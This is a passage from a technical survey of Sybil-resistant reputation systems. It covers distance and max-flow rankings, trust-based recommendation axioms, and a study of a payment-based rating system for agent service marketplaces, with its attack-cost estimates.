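| Strong count, r(1) = r(2) = 1, r(3) = 2 | 1a = 1b, 2a = 2b = 2c, 3b, 3a = 3c = 3d |
| Path count | 1a = 1b, 2a, 2b = 2c, 3b, 3a = 3c, 3d |

With r(m) = m, agents 3a and 3b tie because 3b's two extra reporters rank below 2a. Path count gives 3b credit for those reporters. In the market of 500 agents, the agents at distance 2 would have about five first-level reporters on average, and r(m) = m would split these agents into roughly a dozen groups. No strong count system can split the first level, because every agent there has the viewer as its best reporter, so a buyer has to rely on its own records at that level.

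A refinement can also make manipulation possible again. Altman and Tennenholtz's *α-Rank* keeps distance as the main criterion and breaks ties by adding up the values of all reporters, including those on the same level or farther away. In the running example, it ranks h above v because of v's report. Agent v can withdraw that report to tie with h, then move ahead by forming a loop with one fake identity. Strong count and path count avoid this by ignoring every report that doesn't lead away from the viewer.

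Ties also affect how much an attacker can gain from fake identities. Strong incentive compatibility concerns only v's own position, but an attacker may care more about how many good positions it holds. Suppose v reports on 950 fake identities and there are 50 honest agents at distance 2. Under plain distance, a buyer that picks at random from that level will meet a fake 95% of the time. With r(m) = m, each fake drops to the bottom of the level because v is its only first-level reporter, and it ties there with the few honest agents that have a single reporter. Path count gives the same protection at distance 2 but not at distance 3, where an accomplice that all 950 fakes report on has 950 shortest chains.

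Every rule in the family also puts great weight on a single report near the viewer. If s reports on v by mistake, v ranks above an agent that all of s's other contacts recommend.

### Distance as a score

Although Altman and Tennenholtz assign no scores, their simplest rule has a natural numerical form, which can be compared with the six axioms for PageRank. Let b(x) again be starting trust, and set

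F(x) = the larger of b(x) and a · (the highest score among agents that have reported on x),

where a is above 0 and below 1. If s is the only seed, with a starting trust of 1, an agent at distance k scores a^k, so h and v score 0.85 each.

This rule satisfies five of Was and Skibski's six axioms and fails only Node Redirect. Bystanders have no effect, an agent's reports affect only its successors, and repeated reports change nothing. Edge Swap holds because agents with equal scores pass on equal amounts, and an isolated agent scores its starting trust. Node Redirect fails because two out-twins that score 0.85 each should merge into an agent that scores 1.7, but the merged agent scores 0.85.

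If new identities get no starting trust, the rule is both value-Sybil-proof and rank-Sybil-proof. Trust shrinks as it passes between agents, so the trust that returns to *v* never exceeds what *v* already had. If an agent's score depends on *v*, it is at most *a* times *v*'s score, so *v* cannot lower the score of an agent that ranks above it. Random Walk Decay violates two of the six axioms and is only value-Sybil-proof.

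However, the group's total score can grow without limit, because v can report on any number of fake identities. If v reports on 1,000 of them, each scores 0.7225, for a total of 722.5. A market that distributes money or votes in proportion to score could not use this rule.

### Recommendations about a service

Andersen, Borgs and colleagues (2008), in *Trust-Based Recommendation Systems*, asked how trust should carry opinions about something outside the graph, such as a service. Some agents, the voters, have a positive or negative opinion of it. Each of the others gets a recommendation of +, − or 0, based on the voters' opinions and on who trusts whom. They began with five axioms:

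- *Symmetry:* names don't matter, and reversing all votes reverses all recommendations.
- *Positive response:* if an agent's recommendation is 0 and it adds a report on a new positive voter, the recommendation becomes +.
- *Independence of irrelevant stuff:* agents out of reach have no effect, and neither do reports made by voters.
- *Neighbourhood consensus:* if everyone a non-voter trusts votes +, and those voters have no other connections, then turning the non-voter into a positive voter changes nobody else's recommendation.
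- *Transitivity:* if s trusts group A more than group B, and B more than C, then it trusts A more than C. To trust A more than B means to get a + when A votes + and B votes −.

Any four of these are compatible, but all five are not. Suppose s has reported on four members of A, three of B and two of C, and each of those three members of B has reported on one further member of C. Between A and B, A wins by four votes to three. Between B and C, B wins by three to two, because the reports of B's members don't count when those members are voting. Between A and C, the members of B have no votes, so by neighbourhood consensus they side with C, which wins by five to four and makes the order circular.

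Andersen and colleagues therefore replace transitivity with two other axioms. *Scale invariance* is Edge Multiplication for recommendations. *Trust propagation* lets an agent bypass an intermediary. If u has k reports on a non-voter v, and v has k reports on others, u can report directly on v's targets instead. Exactly one system satisfies the revised list of axioms. In that system, a random walk starts at the agent that wants advice and follows reports until it meets a voter. The recommendation is + if the walk is more likely to end at a positive voter than at a negative one, − if it is less likely, and 0 otherwise. The walk has no decay factor, so the system has no free parameter.

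This system is also incentive compatible for whole groups. A group that wants positive recommendations can do no better than vote + and report its trust honestly, even if its members can invent agents and add any reports they like. The group has no control over the walk until the walk reaches it, and then the best the group can do is end the walk with a positive vote.

Suppose in the running example h votes against a service and v votes for it. The walk from s ends at each with probability 1/2, so the recommendation is 0, and v cannot raise it with any number of fake voters. Andersen and colleagues compare this with a system that adds up the personalised PageRank of the voters on each side. There, h's 0.786 exceeds v's 0.425, so s gets a − recommendation. If v then forms a loop with a fake identity that also votes +, v's side has 2.83 against 0.425, and the recommendation becomes +.

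Two further systems follow from axioms about majorities. On graphs without cycles, if each recommendation must match the majority of an agent's trusted neighbours, the only possible system is a majority of majorities. This system is incentive compatible as long as attackers cannot create cycles. On graphs where trust is always mutual, a stronger axiom requires that no group of non-voters hold an opinion that most of its outside contacts don't share. The only rule that satisfies it separates positive from negative voters by cutting as few links as possible. *A Novel Approach to Propagating Distrust* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2010) extends the work of Andersen and colleagues to networks in which agents can also declare distrust.

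The incentive result covers only the influence a group can add by cheating, not the influence honest agents have given it. If s had reported only on v, the walk would always end with v's vote, so v could decide what s hears without creating any fake identities.

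## Scores based on flow, and what an attack costs in an agent market

Ranking by distance gives an agent with one supporter near the viewer the same rank as an agent with fifty. *Maximum flow* also follows chains of reports from a viewer, but it adds up what separate chains can carry, so extra support can raise a score.

Each report has a *capacity*, the most trust that can pass along it, which might be the amount of a payment or just 1. A flow from the viewer s to an agent x sends trust along each report, up to its capacity, and every agent in between passes on exactly what it receives. The score of x is the most trust that can reach x. Tang (2008), in *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems*, interprets a capacity as the amount of trust one agent would lend another.

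If each report in the running example has a capacity of 1, v scores 1. Agent h scores 2, because one unit reaches it directly from s and another through v.

A *cut* divides the agents into two sides, with s on one and x on the other. Its capacity is the total capacity of all reports that lead from s's side to x's. No flow from s to x can exceed the capacity of any cut, and by the max-flow min-cut theorem, the maximum flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut.

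### A higher score or a higher rank

An attacker v cannot increase the capacity of the cut that limits its own score. The smallest cut between s and v before the attack can be extended by placing every fake identity on v's side. No honest agent has reported on the fake identities, so the attack adds no reports from s's side to v's side. Agent v's own reports start on v's side, so they don't count toward the cut's capacity. The original capacity therefore still limits the scores of v and each fake identity, which makes maximum flow value-Sybil-proof.

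Rank is less secure because h's score depends partly on v's report. If v withdraws it, h drops from 2 to 1 and ties with v. Tang uses the same three-agent graph to show that maximum flow does not protect rank. v can even move ahead of h if the reports from s to v and from v to h each have a capacity of 2 and the report from s to h has a capacity of 1. In that case h scores 3 and v scores 2, but without v's report h scores only 1.

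This attack works without a fake identity, but a fake identity becomes useful if one of the attacker's identities must still make the report on h. Agent v can then let a fake identity x make the report instead. Nobody has reported on x, so no trust reaches h through x.

Later accounts disagree about whether maximum flow is rank-Sybil-proof. Loiseau, whose slides follow the textbook chapter that Friedman co-wrote, states that it is value-Sybil-proof but not rank-Sybil-proof. Stannat and colleagues say it is both, arguing that no fake identity can score higher than the attacker. The attacks they define add identities and reports but leave the attacker's existing reports on honest agents in place. Their claim holds for these attacks because added reports cannot reduce the flow to h. Under the definition used here, the attacker controls all reports its identities make, so maximum flow is value-Sybil-proof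 but not rank-Sybil-proof.

Cheng and Friedman described a general class of scores based on paths and flows and gave conditions for Sybil-proofness. Comparing distance with maximum flow shows why such conditions are stricter for rank. Suppose a rule gives each chain of reports a value and scores an agent by its best chain alone. The rule is Sybil-proof in both senses if lengthening a chain never raises its value. Distance is one such rule, and the earlier argument for it also applies to the others. Chains reach a fake identity only through v, and the best chain to an agent that ranked above v never passed through v.

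A rule that values a chain by its smallest capacity also meets the condition. Maximum flow doesn't protect rank, because it adds chains together, so h's lead can depend on trust that came through v.

Averaging a rule that protects rank with one that uses more of the graph can lose the protection. Tang proves that a weighted average of two value-proof rules is still value-proof, but finds that averaging can destroy protection of rank even when both rules have it. In the counterexample, two rules disagree about which of two agents is better. Their average gives agent 2 a score of 1 and agent 1 a score of 0.75, but if agent 1 withdraws its report, agent 2 falls to 0.5 and agent 1 moves ahead.

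### Fake identities as good as the original

If v reports on a fake identity, that identity also scores 1. Trust doesn't decay along the way, and v can pass its whole score to any number of others because the rule calculates each agent's flow separately. With 1,000 fake identities, v and its fakes have a total score of 1,001. If v also drops its report on h, they all tie with h, and a buyer that breaks ties at random has a 1 in 1,002 chance of picking h.

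If the market calculated one flow to all of v's identities together, the same cut that limits v's score would also limit their total, which would still be 1. But the market would have to know which identities belong to v, and it could then ignore the fakes.

Seuken and Parkes call maximum flow Sybil-proof as a reputation score, without specifying which kind of Sybil-proofness they mean, and warn that the property does not carry over to work networks, where the fake identities collect work themselves. Stannat and colleagues say that BarterCast, a file-sharing system based on maximum flow, had this weakness. They say its successor, Netflow, reduced the damage by also limiting how much can pass through each member, but was poor at distinguishing contributors from free riders.

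Colluders with different owners can also raise their scores. If ten mediocre services each have a score of 1 from separate honest reports and all report on one another, each score rises to 10. The proof of value-Sybil-proofness doesn't cover this case, because each service has honest support of its own.

### The PageRank axioms that flow breaks

We can compare maximum flow with the six axioms of Was and Skibski by adding a source that can send each agent up to that agent's starting trust, and calculating all flows from this source. In the running example, h keeps its score only if s has a starting trust of at least 2.

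This rule satisfies Node Deletion, Edge Deletion and Baseline. Isolated agents carry no flow to anyone else, a report can only help agents that a chain leads to from its maker, and an isolated agent receives exactly its starting trust. The other three axioms fail:

- *Edge Multiplication* fails because repeated reports add capacity. If s makes each of its reports twice, v's score rises from 1 to 2.
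- *Edge Swap* fails because the origin of trust matters. Suppose s has reported on p and c, and p has reported on a and b, so that a, b and c all score 1. Agents a and b report on x, and c reports on y. Then x scores 1, because all its support passes through the single report from s to p. If b and c trade targets, x scores 2.
- *Node Redirect* fails in the same graph, where the out-twins a and b score 1 each but would still score only 1 after merging.

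Violating the Edge Swap axiom helps here because copies of one program that all get their standing from the same supporter add no more to x's score than one copy would, whereas PageRank would count the trust from each copy. Violating Edge Multiplication lets a large payment count for more than a small one, which makes it possible to charge an attacker for influence.

### Pricing attacks instead of preventing them

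If no rule can remove every gain from fake identities and still spread trust usefully, a designer can try to make those gains expensive. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) proposes a protocol that lets honest users deal with one another reliably while limiting the damage each malicious user can do. When identities are free, however, an attacker can get around a per-user limit by creating more users. A limit tied to money avoids this problem, because splitting a budget among identities doesn't enlarge it.

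In 2011, Post, Shah and Mislove described Bazaar, a system that applies maximum flow to past successful sales in online marketplaces. Bazaar treats a proposed sale as safe if the flow between buyer and seller exceeds the price. This gives a yes or no for one seller, but an agent that needs a new service has to choose among hundreds.

Ramji and colleagues turned the idea into a ranking system called Anduin. They collected records of 66,073,201 payments made through x402 on 16 blockchains between March 23 and August 26, 2026. In these payments, 162,882 buyers paid 50,390 providers a total of $6.1 million. They did this work at Circle, which issues USDC, the dollar-linked token that most of these buyers used. Circle therefore has a commercial interest in the conclusion that payment records alone can support a reputation system.

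Payments in this data run only from buyers to providers, so ordinary maximum flow from a buyer would stop after one step. Anduin therefore follows one payment backwards. A *route* leads from the buyer s to a provider p that s already pays, back from p to another of p's customers, c, and from c to a new provider q.

In Anduin, this step backwards lets an attacker join the route by creating a fake customer and paying p. With maximum flow on a directed report graph, by contrast, all of an attacker's identities score 0 until an honest agent reports on one of them, whatever the attacker spends. The step backwards also breaks Edge Deletion, since q's score depends on the payment from s to p although no chain of payments leads from s to q. *The Trust Fabric* also let trust flow backwards, but a newcomer there could praise the top agent without paying.

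### Three ratings

The capacity of each link is the buyer's recent spending with the provider, w(s, p), or a variant of it. Ramji and colleagues compare three ways to combine the routes to q:

- The *flow rating* is the maximum flow from s to q over all routes.
- The *sum rating* treats each co-customer separately. The *bridge* between s and c is the sum, over the providers that s knows, of the smaller of w(s, p) and w(c, p). Each co-customer contributes its bridge or its spending at q, whichever is smaller.
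- The *amplified rating* is again a maximum flow, but it multiplies the capacity from s to each p by the number of co-customers who have paid both p and q.

Suppose s has paid p $4. One co-customer has paid p and q $8 each, and another has paid them $1 each. The flow rating is 4, because all the flow must pass through the $4 link from s to p. The sum rating is 4 + 1 = 5. The amplified rating is 8, because it doubles the first link to 8 and lets the larger co-customer use most of it.

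Simpler ratings built from the same payments are easy to manipulate. If a provider's score is the total that co-customers have spent on it, a fake customer can make a tiny payment to p and a huge one to its owner's service. The attacker keeps the money from the second payment. Collaborative filtering, the standard method behind shop recommendations, counts the co-customers who have paid q. An attacker can increase this count with two tiny payments per fake customer.

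### What the cost bounds cover

Let m be the total that fake customers pay the known providers of s. Ramji and colleagues prove that the attacker's service q cannot score more than m under any of the three ratings, however many identities the attacker creates.

For the flow and amplified ratings, the proof cuts the network between the known providers and the fake customers. The links across this cut have a total capacity of m, and all trust flowing to q must cross them. Amplification enlarges only the links that leave s, so it doesn't increase the capacity of the cut. For the sum rating, each fake customer contributes at most the size of its bridge to s, which is no larger than what it has paid, and these payments add up to m.

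Fake identities still help the attacker reach the bound. If s has paid p $4, a single fake customer that pays p $8 gives q a sum rating of 4, while two that pay $4 each give it 8. The flow rating stays at 4, because it can never exceed what s has spent with its known providers.

The proof assumes that no honest co-customer has paid q. This assumption hardly matters for the sum and flow ratings, since fake customers can add at most m to what q has earned honestly, but it matters a great deal for the amplified rating. Suppose s has paid p $4, and one honest co-customer has paid p and q $8 each. The rating of q is 4. If the attacker creates a fake customer that pays p and q one cent each, there are two co-customers, so the link from s to p doubles to 8, and the honest customer's payments have enough capacity to fill it. The rating of q rises to 8 for less than five cents, fees included. A fraudulent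 service with one satisfied customer can therefore buy amplified reputation for far less than the bound implies.

All the bounds on spending also assume that the attacker owns none of the providers that s already pays. If the attacker owns one, whatever its fake customers pay that provider comes back to it. Suppose s has spent $10 with such a provider. Each fake customer can then add $10 to the sum rating of another of the attacker's services for two transaction fees, or 3.4 cents at the average fee of $0.017. An attacker can get into this position by running one honest service that s likes. The flow rating limits the damage to the $10 that s spent there.

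Ramji and colleagues count every payment to an honest provider as lost, but the attacker receives the data or computing time it pays for. If it can use or resell what it bought, its real cost is lower than m.

### The test on 813 buyers

The test used payments from the 90 days before June 21, 2026, to predict the first new provider each buyer would pay in the following 30 days. Of 136,646 buyers, only 3,656 paid anyone in those 30 days, and 813 of them paid a new provider that at least two buyers had already used. Those 813 buyers had an average of 381 candidates to choose from.

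To measure attack cost, Ramji and colleagues added a service with no customers to the data and calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to raise it to a given place in all 813 buyers' rankings. In the table, the three Anduin ratings use dollars plus transaction fees as capacities. The third column gives the probability that the provider a buyer chose ranks above another candidate picked at random, with ties counted as half.

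| Rating | Chosen provider ranked first | Chosen provider beats a random one | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage count | 3.7% | 0.807 | $217,539 | $310 |
| Co-customer spending | 12.1% | 0.749 | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | 0.880 | $358 | $50 |
| Flow | 4.8% | 0.758 | $4,673 | $898 |
| Sum | 20.0% | 0.871 | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified | 22.8% | 0.869 | $8,259 | $554 |

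Ramji and colleagues emphasise two results for the amplified rating, but each comes from a different version of it. The version that uses the logarithm of spending as the capacity put the chosen provider first for 23.6% of buyers, against 3.7% for usage counts. The version that uses dollars plus fees did so for 22.8%, and an attack on it costs 20% of the buyers' combined spending of $41,331, against 0.9% for collaborative filtering.

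Usage counts are also a weak baseline for accuracy. Collaborative filtering reached 23.2%, so the two versions of the amplified rating differ from it by about three buyers in either direction. Anduin's advantage over collaborative filtering is that an attack costs 23 times as much, at nearly the same accuracy. For an attack that aims only for a place in the top 25, the ratio falls to 11.

The high price of reaching first place under usage counts depends partly on how usage is defined. Ramji and colleagues define it as the number of distinct buyers, but $217,539 would pay 12.8 million fees, far more than the number of buyers in the data, so the figure must be based on the number of payments. If usage meant distinct buyers, an attacker could beat any provider with about 136,646 fake buyers, for roughly $2,300 in fees.

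The flow rating has the strongest guarantee but the worst accuracy of the three. Popular candidates all reach the ceiling set by the buyer's own spending, so 78% of buyers see ties between several candidates. The sum and amplified ratings drop that ceiling to distinguish between candidates.

An attacker that spends 20% of the buyers' quarterly budget has to divert more than that to make a profit, but the share needed varies widely between buyers. The largest buyer spent $12,612, and first place in its ranking costs $291 under the amplified rating, or 2.3% of its spending. First place with all of the 79 biggest spenders costs $5,490, about 15% of what they spend. The other 734 buyers cost a further $2,769, nearly three quarters of their spending. Anduin therefore protects small buyers well relative to their budgets, but the most profitable target is among the cheapest relative to its budget.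 Under collaborative filtering, first place in that buyer's ranking would cost only $1.86.

The accuracy figures measure how well a rating predicts what buyers do, not how good the providers are. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the buyer's choice, even when that choice was bad.

### Buyers and providers without a rating

Anduin can recommend only providers that a route reaches. Even among the 813 buyers, 9.3% went on to choose a provider that was not on their list. This share rose to 29.5% with 15 days of payments instead of 90. A longer record reaches more providers but also adds competitors for first place. The amplified rating was most accurate with 30 days of payments, when it ranked the chosen provider first for 24.7% of buyers.

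Counting the days on which a buyer paid a provider, instead of the dollars paid, raised accuracy to 25.5% with the 90-day record, the best result in the study. An attacker would have to wait as well as pay, because a buyer's payments to a provider on the same day count as only one day. Ramji and colleagues leave this version out of their main cost comparison because they have no way to express the delay in dollars.

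Several agents that pay from one shared wallet look like a single buyer, which mixes their preferences together. A new provider has no rating until a co-customer pays it, and a buyer that has never paid anyone gets no ratings. Ramji and colleagues suggest starting such buyers with a curated list of approved providers. Whoever compiles that list decides where the first routes begin. If an attacker gets one of its services onto the list and those buyers pay it, the cost bounds no longer hold for them.
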